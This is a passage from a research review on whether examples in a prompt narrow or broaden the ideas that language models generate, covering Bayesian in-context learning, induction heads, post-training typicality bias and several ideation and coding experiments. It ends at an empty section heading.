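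*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Whether models follow Bayes' rule in practice therefore has to be tested, and the results are mixed.

In favour of the theory, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models trained on mixtures of tasks behaved like ideal Bayesian predictors in three different settings. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it up to 128 sample answers from a persona, such as a psychopath, and asked whether it would make a further statement. As the number of samples grew, the probability of an answer that fit the persona rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off, following the S-shaped curve that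 Bayesian updating produces. The fitted Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data. However, the fit assumed that each example counts for less than the one before, whereas an exact Bayesian would give independent examples equal weight on average.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found evidence against the theory that in-context learning is Bayesian in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* If a Bayesian forecaster fills in missing data with its own guesses, its forecasts should stay the same on average, because the guesses contain no new information. Models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 passed this test over short series of guesses, but their forecasts drifted over longer ones. The same drift could affect brainstorming, where a model's early ideas add no information about what the user wants but could still change its later ideas.

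Newer models do better when they reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight classes of protein and told models how likely each class was to produce various measurements. After each measurement, the models had to give the probability of every class. Their answers were nearly exact with reasoning but soon diverged from the correct ones without it. But the task explicitly asked for probabilities, and a model asked for ideas may not calculate them, even if it could.

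### A worked example with ten method families

An invented case illustrates the Bayesian account. Suppose a problem has ten method families, all equally likely to supply an idea. A reader at first assigns a probability of 0.9 to "any family is wanted" and 0.01 to "only this family is wanted" for each of the ten families. The reader then sees three examples, all from family A.

If any family is wanted, three independent examples all come from A with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If only A is wanted, the probability is 1. The examples rule out the nine other "only this family" possibilities. By Bayes' rule,

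$$P(\text{only A} \mid \text{examples}) = \frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.001} = 0.92$$

The next idea has a probability of 0.917 + 0.083 × 0.1 = 0.93 of falling in A, either because only A is wanted or by chance. Each other family has a probability of about 0.008.

Now let ten separate sessions each read the same three examples and produce one idea. If family *k* has probability *p*ₖ in each session, the average number of families that the ten ideas cover is

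$$\sum_{k}\left[1-(1-p_k)^{10}\right]$$

This comes to about 1.7 with the examples and 6.5 without them. The table gives the results for other numbers of examples.

| Examples, all from A | Probability of "only A" | Probability that the next idea is in A | Families covered by ten ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.7 |
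| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

The first example has almost no effect on coverage, but this depends on the reader's initial beliefs. A reader who initially gave "any family" a probability of only 0.5, and each alternative 0.05, would give "only A" a probability of 0.50 after one example.

Three examples from three different families do not narrow the search here. They rule out every possibility that only one family is wanted, so each family keeps its probability of 0.10 and ten ideas still cover 6.5 families on average. A real reader might also consider the possibility that only these three families are wanted, which would cause some narrowing.

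Three examples from one source, such as a single paper, provide only as much evidence as one, because they would share a family whatever the person wanted. In that case, the probability of seeing three examples from A is 0.1 under "any family" instead of 0.001, and the probability of "only A" rises to just 0.10.

### When narrowing pays

Suppose that only one family contains a solution, and that a solver has ten draws, each of which produces one idea. An open search reaches the right family with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. A search narrowed by the three examples almost certainly reaches it if A is right, but has a probability of only 0.08 if A is wrong. If *q* is the probability that A is right, narrowing raises the chance of success when

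$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times 0.08 > 0.65$$

which means that *q* must be above about 0.62.

The threshold rises with the number of attempts the solver can make. Under the same assumptions, it is 10% for one attempt, 25% for three and 95% for thirty. With one attempt, even weak evidence for A justifies following the examples. A large team of agents needs to be nearly certain of A before following them, because an open search would probably find the right family anyway.

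The calculation assumes that one idea in the right family is enough. If a method takes several attempts to get working, repeated draws from A are less wasteful and the threshold falls. The calculation also assumes that the solver draws at random. A solver who deliberately tried each of the ten families once would be sure to reach the right one, so narrowing could not improve the odds.

The probability of 0.92 in the worked example is the reader's belief about which family is *wanted*. It is a different quantity from *q*, which concerns which family *works*. The two values are close if the person who chose the examples knew the answer. If that person just used whatever examples were at hand, the reader can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still search in the wrong place.

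### Attention heads that copy earlier text

The Bayesian account describes a model's behaviour but not the computation behind it. Induction heads may perform part of that computation. They are a type of attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. An induction head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes it more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely. The rule works for any tokens, so a model can use it to repeat text that was not in its training data.

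Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly weakened this ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. Some heads also responded to looser matches, which a model would need to copy an approach instead of a phrase.

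Later experiments confirm that induction heads matter but suggest that other components do too. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences after researchers disabled all their induction heads, but a model with 3 billion still did better than chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that disabling the single strongest head had a clear effect in three small models but little in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the component of the same layer that processes each token separately did as much damage or more.

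Whether induction heads copy wording or methods matters for fixation. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares them with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Removing induction heads hurt the prediction of later tokens in ordinary text more than removing function-vector heads did, but the reverse was true for accuracy on 19 tasks with examples in the prompt. Induction heads therefore seem to explain repeated phrases and layouts better than repeated methods, although none of these experiments measured the variety of a model's ideas.

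### Post-training and typical answers

Models can also produce similar answers without any examples. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually post-train it. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from sample answers, and in preference optimisation, it learns to give the kind of answer that people rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these ratings contain a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text.

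They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. People tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a base model, one without post-training, found its text more probable. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

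where π_ref is the base model's probability and *α* is the strength of the bias. The estimates of *α* were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. Equal correctness does not mean equal quality, however. Clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, so the estimates could include some reasonable preferences.

Preference optimisation maximises this reward but penalises departures from the base model, with a strength *β*. The best possible result under both pressures is

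$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Only the first factor distinguishes equally good answers. If a base model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a *γ* of 3 raises the more typical joke to 0.77 and lowers the other to 0.23.

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimisation reduced it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites Karouzos and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning was a major source of the loss. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues also attribute the loss to fine-tuning, because its data are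 much less varied than the original training text. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can increase or reduce diversity, depending on the model and dataset. Typicality bias is thus a plausible cause of the loss, but probably not the only one.

Language model sessions produced similar ideas even when no examples were shown, so this sameness is not example-induced fixation. In the control condition of the fitness experiment by Deng and colleagues, the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

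Post-training could still strengthen the effect of examples. In the worked example, one example left family A with a probability of 0.19 and each other family with 0.09. If each family counts as one answer and *γ* is 3, A's probability rises to 0.51. This is an extrapolation from the formula, not an experimental result. But if a model nearly always gives the same typical answer, an unusual example may increase variety by drawing it towards a different one.

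### Where the human analogy fails

Deng and colleagues compare a model's token-by-token writing to human association, in which one idea brings related ideas to mind. The comparison is useful for predicting behaviour, but the causes differ. In part-list cueing, reminding people of some items makes the others harder to recall, and the difficulty can last after the reminders are gone. In a model, the probabilities of all continuations must add up to one, so making one continuation more likely makes others less likely. Starting a fresh session without the example removes the effect, and people have no equivalent way to reset.

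People can borrow an idea unconsciously only if they lose track of its source, but a model can compare its ideas with the example because the example stays in the prompt. Deng and colleagues also suspected that instructions to check and revise ideas would help models more than people, because post-training teaches models to follow instructions, while people find it hard to overcome fixation through instructions alone. But attention heads can still copy from the example while it is in the prompt.

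Even the hint explanation applies only partly to language models. A person can ask why somebody chose an example, or notice that nobody chose it. The coding agents in the experiment by Sun and colleagues reproduced flaws from neighbouring code that no one had offered as an example. People also bring different memories to the same example, whereas every session of one model starts from the same learned parameters, so the example is likely to push all of that model's sessions in a similar direction.

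### Predictions about number, similarity and labels

If models treat examples as evidence about the task, their search should narrow more as they see more examples from one family. This narrowing should follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply at a point that depends on how plausible the narrow reading of the task was before any examples.

Examples from different families should narrow the search much less than the same number from one family. Part-list cueing suggests this may not hold for people, since even unrelated reminders impair recall. If induction heads contribute to copying in language models, similar wording should have an effect of its own, so paraphrasing the examples should reduce repeated phrases more than repeated methods.

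Labeling the examples as arbitrary should also reduce narrowing. In the worked example, suppose the label raises the initial probability of "any family is wanted" from 0.9 to 0.999. After three examples from A, the probability that the next idea falls in A is then 0.18 instead of 0.93.

Whether models give labels the right weight may depend on reasoning. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, asked models to estimate a hidden number from a few noisy readings and a sentence about where the number probably lay. An ideal Bayesian would have treated the most precise sentences as worth about 35 extra readings. Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of that value, but GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got all of it with reasoning. In another test, the prompt warned that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong. With reasoning,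 GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 relied on the sentence less when the readings contradicted it, and they did about as well as the ideal Bayesian. Without reasoning, they made little use of the warning. Labels should therefore work better on models that reason before answering, although a typical label, such as "for illustration only", gives no percentage.

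## Experiments that add or remove examples in a model's prompt

When researchers add examples to a language model's prompt and the task has a correct answer, they usually measure accuracy, which can fall even if the model's search hasn't narrowed. On open-ended tasks, they can also compare how varied the answers are.

### Programs for mathematical objects

*FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) tests how well models turn mathematical descriptions into code. The tasks come from FindStat, a public database of rules about objects such as permutations and graphs. These rules include statistics, which turn an object into a whole number, and maps, which turn it into another object. In each task, the model reads a description of a rule and writes a short Python program for it. Dan then runs the program on objects that were not in the prompt.

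An example in this benchmark is an object and the correct result, not a finished program. Dan tested an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, on 199 of the tasks with zero, one, three or five examples.

| Examples | Tasks solved perfectly | All hidden cases correct | Statistics cases correct | Map cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.2% | 63.1% | 50.4% | 70.8% |
| 1 | 40.2% | 53.7% | 58.6% | 50.7% |
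| 3 | 39.2% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 38.7% | 49.1% | 58.2% | 43.5% |

Five examples raised accuracy on statistics by about 8 percentage points and lowered it on maps by 27, yet the number of tasks solved perfectly rose from 70 to 77. The two measures differ because some tasks have far more hidden cases than others. Dan traces the whole drop on maps to three classical maps. The model's programs for these three were right in every case without examples, but in only 0.06%, 1.12% and 12.67% of cases with five examples.

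One of the three maps has 61,219 hidden cases and accounts for 77% of the cases lost across the three. The fall in overall accuracy from 63.1% to 49.1% therefore comes largely from the failure of a single program. The column for maps also cannot be used to judge how the effect grows with the number of examples, because one program that stops working can produce most of the drop at once. The model lost these three tasks but had a net gain of seven, so it must have solved at least ten tasks with examples that it had failed without them.

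The three faulty programs also failed on all five examples in their prompts, so the model had not overfitted its code to those examples. Dan suggests that the model knows a standard method for each of these maps and can recall it from the description alone, but that long examples lead it to try to infer the rule from them instead.

The code for one of the maps suggests a simpler error. A partition is a way of writing a number as a sum, and the map turns each partition into its conjugate. For 4 + 2 + 1, this means counting how many parts are greater than 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1. Both of the model's programs count parts this way, but the one written with five examples starts from a row of zeros and deletes zeros from the end before counting anything. That empties the row, and the program then crashes on every partition except the empty one. Its score of 0.06% is one case in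 1,739.

In this case the model kept the standard method and made a coding mistake. The examples may have contributed to the mistake, perhaps by making the prompt longer, but they contained no method for the model to fixate on. The experiment shows that examples can do harm, but not that they cause fixation. It could not have measured fixation because the model wrote only one program per task in each condition.

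The gain on statistics came entirely from the first example, plausibly because one example is enough to settle details that a description can leave unclear, such as whether counting starts at zero or one.

Examples can also help test the finished program. In a separate experiment on all 2,329 tasks, Dan ran each of the model's programs on the examples from its prompt. If a program failed any of them, the model received the failed cases and wrote a new version. This raised the share of tasks solved perfectly from 37.8% to 42.7%. The faulty programs for the three maps would all have failed this check.

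### Six arithmetic problems and a claimed mental set

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) adapted an arithmetic task from research on people to look for a mental set in language models. In a "shortcut" problem such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, the solver can ignore the 7 on both sides and add 5 and 9. In a "complex" problem such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, the solver has to add all three numbers and subtract 3. A model with a mental set from complex problems would keep adding all three numbers when it reached the shortcut problems.

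The researchers gave three models six problems of each kind, either alone or after examples of the other kind. They did this once asking for a direct answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how many of the six problems each model got right.

| Model and prompt | Shortcut problems alone | Shortcut after complex | Complex problems alone | Complex after shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
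| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, direct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Examples raised the score in eight of the twelve comparisons, left it unchanged in three and lowered it by one problem in the other. With or without examples, correct answers took one step with direct prompts and three with step-by-step prompts.

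Haq and colleagues' results contain no sign that the models carried over a method from earlier problems. The researchers conclude that the models show a mental set because, with step-by-step prompts, the models used more steps than the shortcut needs. But those prompts included an instruction to write steps, and the models wrote just as many without any examples.

With six problems per condition, one problem changes a score by 17 percentage points. Even the largest change in the table, from none right to four, is weak evidence. If examples made no difference and four problems were solved in only one of the two conditions, all four would be solved in the same condition one time in eight. The number of steps also doesn't reliably show which method a model used. A three-step solution could cancel the 7s or add everything up, and a one-step answer doesn't reveal the method. A convincing test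 would need many more problems, with the models' written working sorted by method.

The scores of zero are also odd, because a model as large as Llama 3.1 70B can normally add three small numbers. It may have given answers in a form that the scoring did not accept. If so, the rise from none to four would mean the examples taught it the expected form.

### Television puzzles from 2023

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) was an earlier attempt to connect mental sets with language models. It used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort sixteen clues into four groups of four. Some clues are red herrings that seem to belong in more than one group, so the supposed source of fixation is the puzzle itself, not an example in the prompt. But the researchers also varied the number of solved puzzles that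 the models saw first.

On the 494 real puzzles in the test, the examples made little difference. GPT-4 solved six puzzles with no examples and between three and seven with one to ten examples, while the show's contestants solved 285. Alavi Naeini and colleagues suggest that the examples mainly showed the model how to format an answer, because the links between clues vary so much that one puzzle offers little help with the next.

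The researchers also built an easier set of puzzles, without red herrings, from groups of related words in a dictionary database. On these puzzles, the examples had large effects, in opposite directions for the two models.

| Puzzles solved, out of 494 | No examples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 337 | 320 | 415 | 415 | 428 |
| GPT-4 | 471 | 304 | 279 | 298 | 378 |

GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 when the prompt contained no examples, but lower when it did. The results do not show why. Every puzzle came with the same randomly chosen examples, so other examples might have had a different effect. Both models date from March 2023, so the scores themselves are now only of historical interest.

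### One example sentence and 36 models

Accuracy on puzzles does not measure whether a model's answers have become more alike. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured this directly with a test called Ordered CommonGen. A model receives four words, such as "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee", and must write a sentence that uses them in that order. The researchers used 192 sets of words, each in all 24 possible orders, so a model that follows the instruction must write 24 different sentences for each set.

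Sakai and colleagues then repeated the test with one example in the prompt. For the words "apple", "place", "tree" and "pick", the example answer was "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." This template works for any four words in any order, so a model could get full marks by reusing it. They chose the sentence for this reason, to make the output uniform.

The table gives the results for four of the 36 models. Similarity is the average overlap in wording among the 24 sentences for one set of words, on a scale from 0 to 100.

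| Model | Correct words and order, without → with example | Distinct sentences | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74.4% → 87.8% | 98.3% → 99.4% | 12.5 → 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% → 56.0% | 86.5% → 83.0% | 20.0 → 23.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.1% → 24.3% | 76.2% → 59.5% | 23.6 → 35.7 |
| Mistral Large | 23.7% → 14.5% | 76.5% → 48.6% | 25.3 → 41.0 |

Similarity rose in all 36 models, only partly because they copied the template. A model that copied it would have put the words in the required order more often, as the largest Llama models did. Most of the others followed the order less often than before. They frequently ignored the template and wrote the same ordinary sentence for several different word orders.

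Some models had this habit even without an example. Gemma 2 2B responded to all 24 orders of "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water" with the same sentence about a dog jumping off a dock. The example seems to have strengthened the habit. With it, most models' sentences also became more predictable, as measured with GPT-2 XL, an older language model. An example can therefore make a model's answers more alike without the model copying it, if the answers move towards what the model would typically write anyway. A researcher who checked the answers only for features of the example would miss this effect.

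Counting distinct sentences can miss uniformity too. A model that used the "My favorite words" template for all 24 orders would produce 24 distinct sentences and score 100%, even though they were all based on one idea. This may be why the share of distinct sentences from Llama 3.1 405B rose slightly even as the sentences became more similar.

The experiment did not test a more natural example sentence, so it cannot show whether any example would have had this effect or only one designed to produce it. The researchers also set the models to give their most probable answer, so the results concern variety across different prompts, not across repeated attempts at the same prompt.

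### Six good product ideas

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test of open-ended work. In 2021, students on a business course had proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers took 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 produce another 200 for the same brief. For half of GPT-4's ideas, they also included six highly rated ideas from other students in the prompt, labelled "well received ideas for inspiration". Online panels of about 200 people then rated how likely they were to buy each product and how novel it seemed. Each idea received about 20 ratings per question.

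| | Students | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 with the highest purchase intent | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity within the set | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

The examples raised purchase intent by about three percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = .057). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 6.0, so the examples probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The set with examples also supplied more of the best ideas, 20 compared with 15, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

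Terwiesch and colleagues write that the examples may have "anchored the model more strongly to familiar patterns", because GPT-4's novelty was further below the students' with examples than without. But the direct comparison between the two GPT-4 sets doesn't support this claim. In their statistical model, novelty was 1.1 percentage points lower with examples (confidence interval −3.9 to +1.7, p = .431). The data are compatible with no effect on novelty, and also with a loss as large as the gap between GPT-4 without examples and the students.

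The diversity of the ideas provides better evidence of anchoring. Ideas in the set with examples were slightly more similar to one another, by 0.014 on the cosine measure (p = .036). Two other measures gave conflicting results. The average length of a link in the shortest network connecting all the ideas fell from 0.336 to 0.311 with examples, a sign of less diversity. But the similarity of each idea to the average of the rest also fell, from 0.650 to 0.639, which is a sign of more diversity.

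Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so the researchers also had a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrite all 400 ideas in one neutral style. GPT-4's rewritten ideas were more similar to one another than the students' were, by 0.154 without examples and 0.186 with them. The difference of 0.032 is the estimated effect of the examples, more than twice the original estimate. Differences in writing style may therefore have hidden part of the narrowing.

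Even so, the effect is small compared with how similar GPT-4's outputs were without examples. On the original texts, GPT-4's similarity score started 0.193 above the students', and adding examples increased this gap by only 0.014.

Two features of the method make the effect hard to estimate precisely. First, GPT-4 produced its ideas ten at a time, with its earlier ideas or summaries of them still in the prompt. Later batches also included an instruction not to repeat them. After the first ten ideas, the prompts for the set "without examples" therefore contained existing ideas too. Second, each set seems to come from a single chain of requests, in which one early idea can influence many later ones. The significance test treats the ideas as independent, so the p-value of .036 probably overstates the evidence. Several separate chains per condition would have been more informative.

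How the examples are labelled may also matter. GPT-4's prompt described the six ideas as well received, and in the creature experiments, praising the examples while also stating a preference for similar ideas increased copying. Terwiesch and colleagues did not test unlabelled or poorly rated examples, so the possible gain in purchase intent could come from the quality of the six ideas or from having any examples of the expected format.

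### A different idea for each request

In this experiment, every request for ideas in one condition contained the same six examples. In an experiment with GPT-4o, Terwiesch and colleagues also tried including a different student idea in each request. For each of 100 student ideas, the model proposed ten other products that would solve the same problem, and the researchers picked one at random. They measured the diversity of the resulting 100 ideas as the average distance between them, and compared it with the diversity produced by other ways of varying the prompt.

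| What varied between requests to GPT-4o | Diversity of 100 ideas |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard prompt) | 0.679 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| A random design constraint, such as folding flat | 0.735 |
| A different student idea | 0.739 |
| A random student persona | 0.757 |
| Students' own ideas, for comparison | 0.773 |

Including existing ideas in the prompt therefore does not necessarily make a set of ideas narrower. GPT-4o's ideas were considerably more varied when each request included a different existing idea than when requests included none. The sonnets had little effect, so the text that differed between prompts had to be relevant to the task.

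Besides serving as examples, the student ideas gave the model 100 problems that people had thought of, and the model was told to depart from the original solution. Repeating one student idea 100 times with the same instructions would have shown how much of the gain came from changing the idea. Personas and constraints achieved similar diversity without showing the model any solution, so they are an alternative for someone who wants variety but is worried about copying. Studies of seeds for research ideas also leave it unclear where the variety comes from.

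### Where examples help, and the models tested

Examples seem to help most when the prompt leaves something open that a single case can settle, which would explain why one example was enough for the entire gain on FindStat's statistics. The worst losses occurred on tasks the model could already do, including the three classical maps and the easy word puzzles. Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because a program that is right in every case cannot improve, and the three maps stand out because they got worse. But GPT-4's drop from 471 solved puzzles to 279 is far too large to be a side effect of starting near the maximum.

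Examples are most likely to reduce variety when every prompt contains the same example and it has a rigid form. The "favorite words" sentence increased similarity in every model, sometimes by more than half, while six product ideas increased it by about 3% in GPT-4. If the six ideas were for unrelated kinds of product, the Bayesian account would also predict only slight narrowing. But neither experiment compared similar examples with dissimilar ones, so neither tested that prediction.

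A further limitation is that none of these experiments compared prompts with and without examples in a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before it answers. Terwiesch and colleagues included two reasoning models in a comparison without examples. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.752 for diversity, close to the students' 0.773. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.495, the lowest of all the models, because a large share of its ideas were desk organisers. The difference between these two scores is about twenty times the effect of the six examples on GPT-4, so an estimate from one model may be a poor guide to another.

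Sun and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they measured whether its code was secure, not how many different solutions it would try.

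## Experiments in which a model's own earlier ideas act as the examples

In a long session, a model's own earlier ideas can act as examples. When a user asks for ten ideas one at a time, the model writes the tenth with the first nine in its prompt, as if the user had pasted them in. GPT-4's first batch of ideas may have had this effect in the product-idea experiment by Terwiesch and colleagues.

A model's earlier ideas could narrow the range of its later ones, since the Bayesian account predicts that several similar ideas make another of the same kind more likely. They could also widen the range if the model interprets a request for another idea as ruling out those it has already given. There is evidence for both effects, and the result depends largely on what the user asks for.

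### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people online for their fitness product experiment. They excluded those who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, in case they had consulted a chatbot. The remaining 99 each entered ten ideas, one at a time. The researchers also ran 99 sessions of GPT-4o, including the session's earlier ideas in every new request. GPT-4o then labeled the context, need and form of each idea, both the human ideas and its own.

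The researchers measured fixation by how quickly a session accumulated new labels. People averaged 1.020 new labels per additional idea and GPT-4o averaged 1.023, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .90).

Taken together, however, the 990 ideas from people contained 208 different combinations of the three labels, while GPT-4o's 990 contained only 89. Since the rates were nearly equal, the gap must come mainly from sessions repeating one another. Deng and colleagues attribute this to what they call knowledge partitioning, meaning that each person knows a small and different part of the world, whereas every session draws on the same merged knowledge. Raising the model's temperature, which controls randomness, from 1.0 to 1.5 added only eight combinations, and at 2.0 much of the text was garbled.

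### What the rate of new categories can show

The highest possible rate is about 3, with three new labels for nearly every idea. Deng and colleagues treat the distance from this maximum as a sign that early ideas constrain later ones, but independent ideas would also repeat labels by chance. With 9 contexts, 9 needs and 10 forms, labels chosen at random would give a rate of about 1.75. Some labels also suit fitness products better than others, which would lower the rate further. A rate of 1.02 could therefore reflect either strong fixation or a limited stock of ideas.

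Telling these apart would require sessions that wrote ten ideas without seeing the earlier ones, and the experiment had none. The first ideas from separate sessions are a rough substitute, so the table compares ten of them with the ten ideas of a single session. The single-session figures are estimates, calculated as the three labels of the first idea plus nine times the average rate.

| | Labels covered by ten first ideas | Labels covered by one session's ten ideas |
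|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | about 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.2 | about 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1 | about 11 |
| People | 14.3 | about 12 |

All three models covered more labels when they could see their earlier ideas than when they could not. With GPT-5.6 Sol, ten separate sessions together covered barely more than the three labels that a single idea has, while one continuous session covered about twelve. In this comparison, seeing its own earlier ideas broadened a model's search. People showed the opposite pattern, but their ten first ideas came from ten different people, so the difference may reflect differences in what people know rather than fixation.

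One weakness of the comparison is that every request asked for "1 new idea", and in a continuous session "new" also implies that the idea should differ from the earlier ones. The extra range could therefore come from this implied instruction, not from the earlier ideas alone. The early ideas might also still narrow the range, compared with what the model could produce if it knew which ideas to avoid but was not drawn towards their themes. For example, Deng and colleagues suggest that after proposing a device that tracks the user's progress, the model might keep proposing devices with sensors and feedback.

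### Ordinary people and famous founders as personas

If sessions resemble one another because they all start from the same place, giving each one a different starting point should make them more varied. Deng and colleagues tried this with personas, which are short descriptions of a person whose perspective the model should adopt. In one condition, each session received an ordinary persona drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding or a college student who enjoys Zumba. In another, each session's persona was a well-known figure from the fitness business, such as a founder of Peloton or Lululemon.

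Ordinary personas raised GPT-4o's total from 89 combinations to 208, the same total as for people. Personas of business figures raised it to 164. Any creative advantage the business figures have did not carry over, perhaps because the model associates them with much the same products. The first ideas from ten sessions with ordinary personas covered 14.1 labels, close to the 14.3 for ten people, while those from ten sessions with business figures covered 12.3.

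Within a session, ordinary personas lowered the rate of new labels from 1.023 to 0.875, while the business figures had no clear effect (0.985). Deng and colleagues conclude that ordinary personas increase fixation, because the persona stays in the prompt and keeps pulling ideas towards one perspective. This explanation is plausible, but it attributes the narrowing to the persona rather than to the earlier ideas. A model that wrote each of the ten ideas in a separate session with the same persona might cover just as few labels. The experiment did not include that comparison either.

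The trade-off is usually worth making for a team that pools the output of many sessions, because the loss within each session is modest and the gain across sessions is large. A single user who runs one session with one persona has the same loss without the gain.

### Listing ideas and then revising them

A second experiment tested a procedure that Deng and colleagues call chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers prompted the model to list ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and then return ten one-sentence ideas. People followed a similar procedure on a web page, where they entered ten short summaries and then revised them in editable boxes to be more distinct. After exclusions, 83 people remained, so the researchers compared 830 ideas from each condition.

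| Condition | New labels per further idea | Combinations in 830 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.020 | 196 |
| People, list and revise | 1.035 | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 1.023 | 85 |
| GPT-4o, list and revise | 1.354 | 152 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 0.875 | 190 |
| GPT-4o, personas with list and revise | 1.067 | 240 |

Listing and revising considerably widened the range covered in GPT-4o's sessions but had no measurable effect on people's. With personas added, GPT-4o produced 22% more combinations than people did. Most of that lead came from differences between sessions, because the rate within a session (1.067) was only slightly above the human rate.

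Deng and colleagues had expected this difference, but something simpler than fixation may explain the human result. The survey page let participants keep an idea that already felt unique and add detail to it, and some first entries were as brief as "pickleball". Paid participants may have put their effort into reaching the required 75 characters. The experiment shows that this procedure did not help them, but it does not show that people cannot benefit from revision.

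The model's improvement is also hard to attribute to revision. The ordinary sessions produced one idea per request, whereas the list-and-revise sessions produced all ten in a single reply. Their prompt also told GPT-4o to return only the final ideas. GPT-4o does not reason in hidden text before answering, so it had nowhere to write the preliminary titles and may never have made a first list. In that case, the gain came from asking for ten bold and different ideas at once.

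A check by the researchers supports this suspicion. They gave GPT-4o the ten ideas from each one-at-a-time session and asked it to revise them to be bolder and more different. The rate rose from 1.023 to 1.105, about a quarter of the gain from the single-reply version. With personas, it rose from 0.875 to 0.930, which could easily be chance (p = .178), and the number of combinations grew only from 190 to 203.

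This smaller effect has two possible explanations. Ten fully written ideas may keep the model on their themes even when the prompt asks it to move away from them, which would be evidence of fixation on its own output. Or a model may produce more varied ideas when it plans the whole set together, whether or not finished ideas would have constrained it. It would have helped to add a condition in which the model wrote a fresh set of ten in one reply with no instruction to make them different, to separate the effects of planning and instruction.

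### The same experiment on newer models

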